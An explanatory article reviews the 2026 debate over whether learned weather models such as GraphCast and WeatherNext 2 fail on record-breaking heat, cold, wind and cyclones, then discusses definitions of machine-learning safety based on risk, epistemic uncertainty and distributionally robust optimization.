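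The world's land, excluding Antarctica, is divided into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, the existing record is the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Each midnight or noon UTC in 2020 when a cell's temperature exceeded its existing record for that month counts as one heat record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records that year. The heat records make up about 0.09% of the year's combinations of cell and time, so a model could fail on every one with little effect on its average score.

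Over the whole of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the smaller error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days.

The learned models also forecast too few records. When the weather broke a record, they usually underestimated the heat, cold or wind, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. HRES predicted about as many records as occurred in its own reference data, and its errors depended much less on the margin. The results for 2018 were similar.

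Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang says the models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling" at the extremes of their training data. This resembles the upper limit on a random forest's predictions, but neural networks like these have no such limit built in, so the ceiling is a hypothesis about what they learnt.

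Forecasting a local record is also a weak form of extrapolation. A temperature of 40 °C was new to London in July 2022, but a model trained on global data would have had many examples of it from elsewhere. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and adds that an atmosphere can be unfamiliar without breaking any record. The record is also in the weather to be predicted, while the model's input, the atmosphere two days earlier, may be unremarkable. The version of GraphCast used for 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, which may already have included values beyond some of the 2017 records.

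### Why a perfect forecast is too low on record days

In October 2026, three groups published replies, objecting mainly to what the learned models are trained to predict. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are deterministic, so they return a single value for each place and time. Models trained to minimise squared error learn to return the mean of the possible outcomes given the current weather. If the temperature could be 36 or 40 degrees with equal probability, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38, even though 38 may never happen.

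Suppose that, given everything a forecaster can know two days ahead, the temperature will be normally distributed with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 1, and the record is 40. A perfect forecast of the mean is 38, and over many such days it will be neither too high nor too low. About one such day in 44 breaks the record. The average temperature on those days is

38 + φ(2) / (1 − Φ(2)) = 38 + 0.0540 / 0.0228 ≈ 40.4,

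where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its distribution function. The perfect forecast is therefore about 2.4 degrees too low on record days. It has not failed to extrapolate. We have simply picked out the days on which the temperature turned out to be unusually high.

The shortfall grows on more extreme days, from 3.3 degrees on days above 41 degrees to 4.2 on days above 42. The increase is nearly linear, like the one that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of a ceiling. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given state of knowledge, a perfect forecast of the mean is too low on average over the outcomes above any threshold, and that raising the threshold never reduces the average shortfall.

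Selecting cases by their outcome also rewards bad forecasts. A forecaster who predicted 40.4 on every such day would have a typical error of 0.3 degrees when the record fell, and would beat all others if only record days were scored. Over all days, her forecasts would be 2.4 degrees too high on average. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because scoring only extreme days gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate.

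Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma, so they also reported errors over all days, counted false alarms, and compared GraphCast with HRES on the cases in which both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better in that last comparison, which avoids selecting cases by outcome. However, Van Velthoven and colleagues later found that its result depends on the reference data.

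The selection effect explains why the learned models fell short on record days and why the shortfall grew, but it does not by itself explain why HRES fell short by less. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) attribute this to HRES being a single simulation of how the weather might develop, which does not shrink towards the mean. In the example above, though, that would not help. A simulation that behaved like a random draw from the same distribution would also average 38 degrees on the days that later broke the record, because the draw would carry no information about which days those will be. Its root mean square error on those days would be 2.6 degrees, compared with 2.4 for the forecast of the mean.

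So HRES must have had some other advantage on record days, such as better information, a tendency to exaggerate or a more favourable reference. There is evidence that it exaggerates heat. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test on 2022, HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred but about the right number of cold and wind records.

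### Misses and false alarms

Zhongwei Zhang, the first author of the disputed study, also co-authored that test. Biegert and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, and scored all four against the same data. The table gives the share of records that each model missed, followed by the share of the records it forecast that did not happen.

| Records in 2022 | HRES | GraphCast | Aurora | Pangu-Weather |
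|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47%, 65% | 70%, 50% | 73%, 29% | 82%, 50% |
| Cold | 49%, 46% | 70%, 37% | 65%, 22% | 94%, 43% |
| Wind | 62%, 62% | 91%, 68% | 90%, 36% | 96%, 76% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every kind, but it also raised more false alarms for both heat and cold than the others. All four did poorly on wind records, and the learned models missed at least 90% of them.

A model's rank therefore depends on how heavily the score penalises each kind of mistake. When Biegert and colleagues averaged squared errors over observed records only, which leaves false alarms unpenalised, HRES generally came first for heat, cold and wind, as in the original study. They then used a threshold-weighted squared error, which includes every day but ignores differences below the record. If the record is 40, a forecast of 39 on a day that reaches 41 receives a penalty of 1, and a forecast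 of 41 on a day that reaches 39 receives a penalty of 3. With false alarms penalised this heavily, HRES did considerably worse than all the learned models at longer lead times.

Neither weighting of missed events against false alarms is right for everybody. Missing a deadly heatwave usually does far more harm than issuing a needless warning, so a city's emergency planners might reasonably prefer HRES. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the threshold-weighted squared error favours models trained on squared error.

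Their remaining test removes the effect of systematic over- and underprediction. It converts each model's forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical procedure, then measures how well those probabilities predict whether the record will be exceeded. The procedure preserves the order of the forecasts, so a model that always predicts two degrees too low is not penalised. On this test, HRES no longer consistently beat the learned models. A related breakdown of the scores showed that the forecasts of all four models contained similar amounts of information about extremes, with slightly less in Pangu-Weather's. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) had used the same approach and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings.

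Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that this procedure is fitted and tested on the same days, so it measures what a forecast could be worth after an ideal correction. A forecaster would have to learn the correction from earlier years, which contain few comparable records.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A probabilistic forecast avoids the problem of choosing one number. Weather services produce one from an ensemble, which is a set of possible forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions. If 10 of the 50 runs break a record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Newer learned models also produce ensembles, and they are trained with scores that reward an accurate spread of outcomes as well as an accurate central value.

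The Brier score measures how good such a probability *p* is. It is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. In the earlier example, the correct probability of 2.3% scores 0.022 on average over all days, while a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. On record days alone, the exaggerated 50% forecast scores better, with 0.25 against 0.95 for the correct probability. The Brier score is called a proper score because, over all days, no forecaster can expect to improve it by giving a probability she does not believe.

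To measure how far beyond the record a forecast puts the temperature, Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues both use the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score. For a record *u* and an outcome *y*, it is

∫ from *u* to ∞ of [*F*(*z*) − 1{*y* ≤ *z*}]² d*z*,

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than *z*, and 1{*y* ≤ *z*} is 1 if the outcome is no higher than *z* and 0 otherwise. On a day that stays below the record, the score adds up the squared forecast probabilities of exceeding each higher temperature, so false alarms cost something. On a record day, it penalises a forecast that puts too little probability on temperatures as high as the one observed. The threshold comes from past data and every day counts, so the score does not reward exaggeration.

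### Heat

Wessel and colleagues used heat over land in 2022 to compare the European physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. In forecasts made three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score for heat records by 24%, and GenCast by 21%. A standard statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble improved its score by 14%. On average, both learned ensembles gave records about the right probability, while records occurred 48% more often than the uncorrected physics-based ensemble predicted.

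They also counted the records that were hotter than every member of an ensemble. The share was 39% to 45% for the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time, 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, and 11% to 21% for GenCast. These shares need careful interpretation because they again cover only days chosen by their outcome. In the example with a mean of 38, every member of a perfect 50-member ensemble would be below the actual temperature on 60% of record days. With 64 members, the size of WeatherNext 2, the share would be 52%, so ensemble size could explain a small part of the difference. The statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but it also made the ensemble forecast too many records.

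Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, also on 2022 data, and moved the threshold beyond the record in steps scaled to each place's normal variation. In forecasts two days ahead, the ensembles improved the threshold-weighted score by 18% to 34% at the record and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. The larger improvement beyond the record appears to show that the ensembles can extrapolate.

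However, most of the second improvement comes from days when no such extreme occurred. Only 28 cell-times in the year went that far beyond the record, some of them probably in the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times too often, and the learned ensembles did better mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, three of the four learned ensembles had a worse threshold-weighted score than the physics-based one. Even with the threshold set at the record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from days when no record was broken. Raising fewer false alarms is a real improvement, but it does not show that a model can predict unprecedented heat when it occurs.

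### Cold and wind

The evidence for cold is better on this point. Two days ahead, the four learned ensembles improved the threshold-weighted score by 34% to 41% with the threshold at the record, and by 20% to 42% with it two standard deviations beyond the record. All four also did better on the extremes that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average score on those 203 cell-times was 0.38, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74. Ten days ahead, the advantage was smaller, and U-Cast fell slightly behind at the most extreme threshold.

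For wind, the results depend on the model. Two days ahead, with the threshold set at the record, three of the learned ensembles scored 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 each scored about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. ArchesWeatherGen was the only learned ensemble that scored better than the physics-based one at every lead time and every threshold up to two standard deviations beyond the record.

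### The choice of reference data

Nobody measures the temperature in every cell of a global grid, so the temperatures used to score forecasts are themselves estimates. Two such estimates are ERA5 and HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast. HRES-fc0 comes from a newer version of the physics-based model with a finer grid. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and mainly scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. As a check, they also scored operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against HRES-fc0, and HRES still did better.

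Van Velthoven and colleagues re-evaluated the deterministic forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid, changing only the reference. The table gives root mean square errors for forecasts two days ahead, on the same set of records from ERA5.

| Records | Measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C) | HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
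| Cold (°C) | ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold (°C) | HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, every learned model is more accurate than HRES when scored against ERA5 and less accurate when scored against HRES-fc0. For heat, this reversal also appears in the cases where a learned model and HRES both forecast a record, so it does not depend on selecting cases by outcome. The two reference datasets often differ on whether a record was set. On this grid, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records in 2020 and HRES-fc0 had 4,102, with only 2,548 in common.

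HRES keeps its advantage for wind under both references, which makes wind the strongest part of the original finding. Two other factors could also explain this advantage. HRES forecast 4,438 wind records, compared with 2,676 in ERA5, and a model that overpredicts extremes does well on record days. HRES-fc0 had 5,096 wind records, almost twice as many as ERA5, so models trained on ERA5 had learnt from data with weaker wind extremes.

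The choice of reference also affects how ensembles compare. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched the reference to HRES-fc0, three of the four learned ensembles generally became worse than the physics-based one at the heat-record threshold, though they mostly recovered at more extreme thresholds. The exception was WeatherNext 2, which its developers had trained on ERA5 and then adjusted to HRES-fc0. Wessel and colleagues found the same pattern with a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5, which beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but was the worst of all the models when scored against HRES-fc0.

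Weather station measurements offer a more independent check, although both references also use them. At 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10% at a lead time of three days and by 19% at three and a half days. GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the learned ensembles' advantage for heat is real, but it covers only one year and doesn't include cold or wind.

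### Tropical cyclones

Strong winds matter most in tropical cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared learned ensembles with the European physics-based ensemble on 178 storms that reached hurricane strength between 2021 and 2025. For each storm, they turned each ensemble's predicted positions into a probability map and measured how much probability the map gave to the storm's actual path.

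The learned ensembles were better at predicting where a storm would go. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms that enough members of each ensemble had predicted. GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble on 78%. Both learned models also located the areas of strongest wind more accurately.

The learned models, FGN and GenCast, were worse at predicting wind strength. At short and intermediate lead times, both underestimated the peak wind relative to HRES-fc0, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of it. Both learned models still reproduced the tendency for cyclones with lower pressure to have stronger wind. The rank correlation between pressure and wind was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in HRES-fc0.

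Weak predicted winds could come from a failure to extrapolate or from the training labels. ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that reproduced it perfectly would underestimate them too. The winds of both learned models were closer to ERA5's than to those of HRES-fc0, even after developers had adjusted the models to HRES-fc0.

### What remains shown about extrapolation

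The replies show that large errors on record days are poor evidence of a ceiling in the models' predictions, but they don't show that learned models can extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues write that their results do not rule out limits beyond the training distribution, but that such limits do not currently make the learned ensembles worse than the physics-based one at forecasting record heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues also reject the general claim that learned models fail, without claiming that they succeed in general.

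A more direct test is to control which data a model is trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They trained one version on all the data and another on data without any cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. They then tested both on later category 5 cyclones. The two versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately.

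The October replies do not undermine this result. Both versions were tested on the same storms, chosen in the same way, and had the same training objective and reference data, so the selection effect cannot explain the difference between them. The result is good evidence that this model could not extrapolate from weak cyclones to strong ones. But FourCastNet is an older deterministic model, and nobody in this dispute has repeated the experiment with the newer ensembles. In August 2026, Hassanzadeh and colleagues still listed unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI weather models.

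Sun and colleagues also removed the strong cyclones from the training data for only one ocean basin at a time. The model then had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because it had learnt from strong storms elsewhere.

In April 2024, Dubai received about twice as much rain as the region's highest amount in the training data. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun and colleagues report that GraphCast forecast the event accurately eight days ahead, while FuXi predicted too little rain. They attribute GraphCast's success to learning from similar storms in other parts of the world, which they call translocation. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms around Dubai.

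## Safety as low risk and low epistemic uncertainty of harm

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines making a system safer as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful outcomes. This definition distinguishes between models that have the same error rate but differ in the harm their errors can do. A sepsis model and a film recommender, for example, may be wrong equally often, but only the sepsis model's errors can kill someone. Varshney took the definition from the philosopher Niklas Möller and colleagues, who study safety across all kinds of engineering, and he and Alemzadeh later applied it to a wider range of systems.

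### Harm, risk and uncertainty

A harm is an unwanted outcome whose severity exceeds some threshold. Many errors fall below it, such as a streaming service compressing a few seconds of video too much or a news site putting the wrong story at the top. A missed diagnosis, an unjustified prison sentence or a wrongly refused loan can be a harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) takes a similarly broad view of harm, which includes bias and loss of privacy, but objects to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering.

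Risk, for Varshney, is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. If *c* is the cost of an outcome and *h* is the threshold, we can write his verbal definition as

risk of harm = E[*c*·1{*c* > *h*}],

where 1{*c* > *h*} is 1 if the cost exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. This is narrower than the usual risk in machine learning, which averages the loss from every error.

Under epistemic uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or only partly known because we lack knowledge that someone could in principle obtain. A bet on a fair die carries risk but no epistemic uncertainty, since we already know the odds.

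Minimising estimated risk may not be enough to make a system safe. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to the risk analysis, lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars per life saved, so the ship should have none. Hansson thinks a good engineer would include them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

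### Why a low average loss is not enough

Varshney argues that minimising the average training loss addresses risk but not epistemic uncertainty. The training examples may come from a different distribution than future cases, and if that distribution can't be identified, the usual corrections for covariate shift can't be applied. Even when the distribution is right, some inputs are too rare to appear in the training data, and the model's inductive bias determines its output on them.

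The loss may also fail to measure harm to people. Suppose a sepsis model gives a 30% risk to a patient who develops sepsis and a 70% risk to one who doesn't. The squared loss is 0.49 in both cases, but the first patient may die for lack of treatment while the second has some needless tests. Harm also depends on whose interests count. A loan applicant wants the loan, the lender wants borrowers who repay, and society wants fair treatment of different groups. Varshney notes that the usual loss functions match the lender's view.

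Varshney's remaining argument concerns models that handle only a few cases. Suppose each patient has a 1% chance of a harm with cost 1, so the risk is 0.01. A clinic with ten patients will probably see no harm, but there is a 9.6% chance that its average cost will be at least 0.1, ten times the risk. Varshney says that for a handful of patients we should care more about the maximum error than the average. But the problem here is a weakness of expected cost, which his own definition uses, rather than epistemic uncertainty, since all the probabilities in the example are known. *Safety*, a chapter of his later textbook, describes the goal as minimising two kinds of uncertainty, one of which is aleatoric uncertainty, or randomness.

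Varshney divides applications into Type A, such as medicine, lending and sentencing, where errors can do serious harm, and Type B, such as video streaming, where they can't. He observes that Type B developers tend to have less epistemic uncertainty, since they can train on billions of examples and experiment freely. He acknowledges that low harm and low uncertainty don't always go together. AI weather models have decades of global data to learn from, but failing to predict a heatwave can still kill people.

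### A choice between two models

Suppose a hospital must choose between two models, and all the costs involved count as harms. Model A's expected cost is known to be 0.01 per patient. Model B's is 0.005 on familiar inputs, but there is a region of inputs where nobody has tested it. At most 1 patient in 1,000 falls in that region, and the cost there is at most 100. Model B's expected cost is therefore somewhere between 0.005 and

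0.005 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.105.

B would look twice as good as A on a test set with no patients from the region. B has the lower known risk but A has the lower epistemic uncertainty, and the definition gives no rule for weighing one against the other. Hansson points out that the less uncertain option keeps risks within stricter bounds, which suggests choosing A. B's risk could be ten times A's risk of 0.01.

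Yet B may well be the better model. Even if the harm in the region is 100, B has lower expected harm than A as long as fewer than 1 patient in 20,000 falls there. The hospital could check 60,000 randomly chosen patients, and if none falls in the region, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 20,000. The upper limit on B's expected harm then drops to 0.01, the same as A's expected harm. Unlike a comparison of test scores, the definition gives the hospital a reason to collect this information.

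Which model is safer can also depend on the threshold for harm. Suppose A's expected loss of 0.01 comes from a 1% chance of a loss of 1, B's 0.005 comes from a 0.5% chance of the same loss, and only losses above 10 count as harms. Neither model then has any known risk of harm, but B might still cause harm in the unexplored region. A is therefore safer under this definition, although it makes twice as many errors on familiar inputs.

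### Four strategies from engineering

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the safety literature into four strategies, which Varshney applies to predictive models.

| Strategy | In engineering | In a predictive model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An airship without hydrogen | An interpretable model, or one without non-causal features |
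| Safety reserves | A bridge that can bear twice its maximum load | A limit on how far the model may fall short of the best possible one under any plausible conditions |
| Safe fail | A switch that stops the train if the driver collapses | Abstention, with a person deciding instead |
| Procedural safeguards | Audits, training and warning signs | Software that warns novices about mistakes, and open code and data |

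Engineers use safety reserves to guard against uncertainty as well as risk. Hansson lists five things that a bridge's extra strength protects against: heavier loads than expected, weaker materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the bridge might fail, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often put probabilities on the first two, but the other three are mistakes in the calculation or its foundations. Möller's *Safety and decision-making* likewise argues that risk reduction alone cannot explain common engineering principles.

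Varshney also applies the idea of a reserve to fairness by limiting the ratio of a protected group's risk of harm to everyone else's.

To fail safely, a classifier needs a suitable criterion for when to abstain. Many classifiers abstain when an input is close to the boundary between two classes, where confidence is low. Varshney warns that distance from the boundary means little in regions without training data, because the model's inductive bias determines the boundary there. He would always send a rare combination of features to a person, but this takes time. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) points out that a self-driving car that hands a decision to its driver may crash before the driver reacts.

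Varshney says that open code, one of the procedural safeguards, is not enough for a public audit, because a model's behaviour depends on its data as much as on its software.

### Are interpretable models inherently safe?

Varshney argues for interpretable models because shortcut features are very hard to spot in a deep network. In a model that people can read, such as a short list of rules, they can find the shortcut and remove it. Excluding features that have no causal relation to the outcome serves the same purpose. Accuracy on ordinary test data may fall, but Varshney argues that the model becomes safer because epistemic uncertainty falls. For example, doctors would have objected if the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues had instead been readable models that listed "comes from Mount Sinai" as a sign of pneumonia.

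Interpretability seems closer to inspection, a procedural safeguard, than to inherent risk management, because reading a model does not remove a hazard. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes inherent risk management as eliminating a hazard or reducing it until its consequences are tolerable. An airship without hydrogen meets that standard. A readable model with a bad rule is as dangerous as an unreadable one with the same rule until someone notices the rule and deletes it.

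People can also understand a model without knowing whether it is right. A straight line relating a spring's length to the weight on it is easy to understand, but it doesn't show that the spring will bend out of shape at sixty kilograms. Doctors can see what an interpretable model will predict for an unfamiliar patient and check the prediction against what they know, but if they know nothing about such patients, they still can't tell whether it is right.

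The causal criterion is also hard to apply. The ink marks in the skin-cancer pictures are causally related to cancer, because doctors draw them in response to how the spot looks. A stricter rule that admits only causes of the disease would exclude the marks, but it would also exclude fever from a sepsis model, because fever is an effect of the infection. Removing a feature also may not remove the information it carries, as in the kidney model without the time of day.

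Vonderhaar and colleagues argue that explaining a complex model's decision afterwards does not guarantee that the model will handle the next input properly, because the explanation describes only that decision. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds that engineers cannot inspect the internals of large networks for gaps in what the training data covered. Both points support Varshney's worry about complex models, but they do not show that interpretable ones are safe. A more promising argument is that, for some interpretable models, one can calculate how far their predictions can differ from those of a trusted model.

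### How low is low enough?

The definition can rank some systems by safety, but it cannot establish that any of them is safe, because it sets no acceptable level of risk or uncertainty. The National Academies, by contrast, consider a system safe when its risk, defined by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, is below the level that society tolerates. That level varies with context. For example, the Wright brothers accepted far more risk than airline passengers do today.

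Model A is safe if the hospital tolerates an expected harm of 0.02, but unsafe if it tolerates only 0.007. Model B could be safe or unsafe at either threshold. The National Academies' definition has no separate term for epistemic uncertainty, so whether B is safe depends on its expected harm, which nobody knows. The National Academies treat this as a problem of evidence and warn against trusting a model on inputs outside the coverage of its training data. They also admit that coverage is hard to define for images, since every image is far from every other.

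Very strict thresholds are also hard to meet and to verify. According to the National Academies, current validation methods allow some critical software to reach failure rates below one in a billion. In contrast, a 5% error rate on ImageNet is considered excellent. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in a billion by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

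More recent definitions for robots also use thresholds, but cover more than the model. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adopts ISO 12100, an international machinery standard that defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. The standard distinguishes a hazard, such as a hot surface, from a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, requires a safety claim to define the hazards, specify who has the authority to intervene, and include evidence from the relevant conditions. On this view, the same wrong prediction can be harmless in one hospital and deadly in another, depending on what the staff do with it.

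Varshney mentions that safety engineers distinguish nominal safety, which means complying with regulations and design criteria, from substantive safety, which is how the system performs over the long term. He leaves the distinction for future work, but it means that meeting a formal threshold may not be enough to make a system safe.

### Measuring what nobody knows

Developers who want to reduce epistemic uncertainty need a way to measure it, but researchers have not agreed on one. One common choice is the entropy-based disagreement between members of an ensemble, while *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measures based on variance. The two can rank patients differently. Suppose two models give one patient sepsis risks of 40% and 60%, and another patient 0% and 18%. The entropy-based disagreement is 0.020 for the first patient and 0.067 for the second, so the second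 patient's risk appears more uncertain. The variance is 0.010 for the first patient and 0.008 for the second, which reverses the ranking.

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about a model's parameters, which more training data would reduce. Others also count mismodelling, where the form of the model is wrong. Vonderhaar and colleagues look at the training data instead, and take high epistemic uncertainty as a sign that the data do not cover all the inputs the model may receive. They propose checking the data against a structured list of relevant characteristics, such as those of emergency vehicles. This is practical, but it will miss any characteristic that whoever wrote the list didn't think of.

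Varshney doesn't choose a measure in his paper. He says more mathematical precision is possible, and that the essential point is to reduce both the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones.

### Could probabilities do the whole job?

Some decision theorists hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty. The definition's two parts would then merge into one. A hospital that took this view could assign a probability *q* to the worst case for Model B and 1 − *q* to the best case. B's expected cost would be

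0.005 + 0.1·*q*,

which is lower than A's if *q* is below 5%.

Varshney follows Möller in keeping risk and uncertainty separate, though he grants in a talk for the Carnegie Council, *When it comes to machine learning, are safety and ethics the same thing?*, that a Bayesian may reject the distinction. This hardly rebuts the Bayesian view, but Hansson argues against it because he finds it difficult to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong.

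A Bayesian might answer that probabilities can justify lifeboats on the unsinkable ship. Suppose the builder calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of sinking, but there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is one in ten thousand. The overall probability is then about a hundred times the calculated one, which makes lifeboats much more sensible. But the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and so is *q*. A hospital that guesses 1% will choose Model B and one that guesses 20% will choose Model A, with no data to show which guess is right. Keeping epistemic uncertainty separate at least makes it clear that the choice depends on a guess.

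*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proposes a compromise that uses probabilities but judges the risk of harm by a cautious theory that is still plausible given the evidence. This gives an upper bound on the true risk. As long as a cost of 100 in the unexplored region remains plausible, the approach would put Model B's cost at up to 0.105. The drawback is false alarms, because some simple theories that fit even a very large dataset may class harmless actions as harmful.

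Some uncertainty will remain when a model goes into use, however it is measured. Vonderhaar and colleagues therefore add a third requirement to low risk and low epistemic uncertainty, that the system must prevent severe harm when something unexpected happens. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) goes further and defines safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainties in inputs, goals, training data or deployment conditions. No model can withstand every conceivable uncertainty, so developers must specify which conditions a model has to cope with before they can test it against such a definition.

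## Safety as bounded error over a set of possible distributions

Developers can specify the conditions that a model must cope with by stating a set *U* of probability distributions that future cases might come from. The model *f* then counts as safe if its risk stays within a limit ε under every one of them:

R_Q(*f*) = E_Q[*L*(*f*(X), Y)] ≤ ε for every distribution *Q* in *U*.

The set *U* usually surrounds the training distribution *P*. Unlike Varshney's definition, this one gives a yes-or-no answer. If the hospital choosing between Models A and B tolerates an expected cost of 0.02 per patient, and *U* includes every distribution the hospital cannot rule out, Model A passes and Model B fails. Model B fails because its expected cost could be as high as 0.105, however unlikely that is.

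Training a model to do well by this standard is called distributionally robust optimization. It looks for the model with the lowest worst-case risk:

min over *f* of max over *Q* in *U* of R_Q(*f*).

Ordinary training is the special case in which *U* contains only one distribution, the one that gives equal probability to each training example.

### The usual sets

One common choice is a divergence ball, which *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines as all distributions whose divergence from a reference distribution is at most *r*. An example is the chi-squared divergence,

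χ²(*Q*, *P*) = E_P[(*q*(Z)/*p*(Z) − 1)²],

where Z is a case (an input with its label) and *p* and *q* are the densities of *P* and *Q*. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the training data and about 1% of future cases. The density ratio is about 21 for this subgroup and 0.99 for everyone else, and the divergence is 0.2. In general, risk can rise by at most the square root of χ² times the variance of the loss under *P*. A classifier with a 2% error rate therefore has an error rate of at most 8.3% anywhere in a ball of radius 0.2.

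With common divergences such as chi-squared, the ball contains only distributions whose support lies within that of the reference distribution, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out. If the reference is the training data of a hospital that admits only adults, no distribution in the ball includes infants, whatever the ball's radius.

A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training distribution, so it can include distributions with cases that never occur in training. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a new camera makes every picture 0.01 brighter on a scale from 0 to 1, and we measure distance by brightness, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. If the loss changes by at most *K* per unit of distance,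 risk can rise by at most *K* times the Wasserstein distance, which is 0.02 in this example if *K* = 2. This bound requires a loss that changes smoothly, so it does not apply to a classifier's error, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two classes.

The set can also consist of all mixtures of known groups, such as age groups in unknown proportions. The risk of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so no mixture has a higher risk than the worst group. Safety then means a limit on the worst group's risk. This definition doesn't cover unlisted groups or changes within a group.

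### Comparing a model with the best achievable

A limit on risk alone ignores the fact that some conditions are hard for every model. For their safety reserves, Varshney and Alemzadeh instead compare the model with the best possible one. They write θ for the unknown conditions, R(*f*, θ) for the model's risk under them and R*(θ) for the lowest risk that any model could achieve there. The developer then limits or minimises one of two quantities:

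max over θ of R(*f*, θ)/R*(θ), or max over θ of (R(*f*, θ) − R*(θ)).

The ratio corresponds to an engineer's safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. The choice between absolute and relative risk can change which model wins, as in this invented example:

| | Error with good monitors | Error with faulty monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 2% | 10% |
| Neural network | 3% | 13% |
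| Linear model | 6% | 12% |

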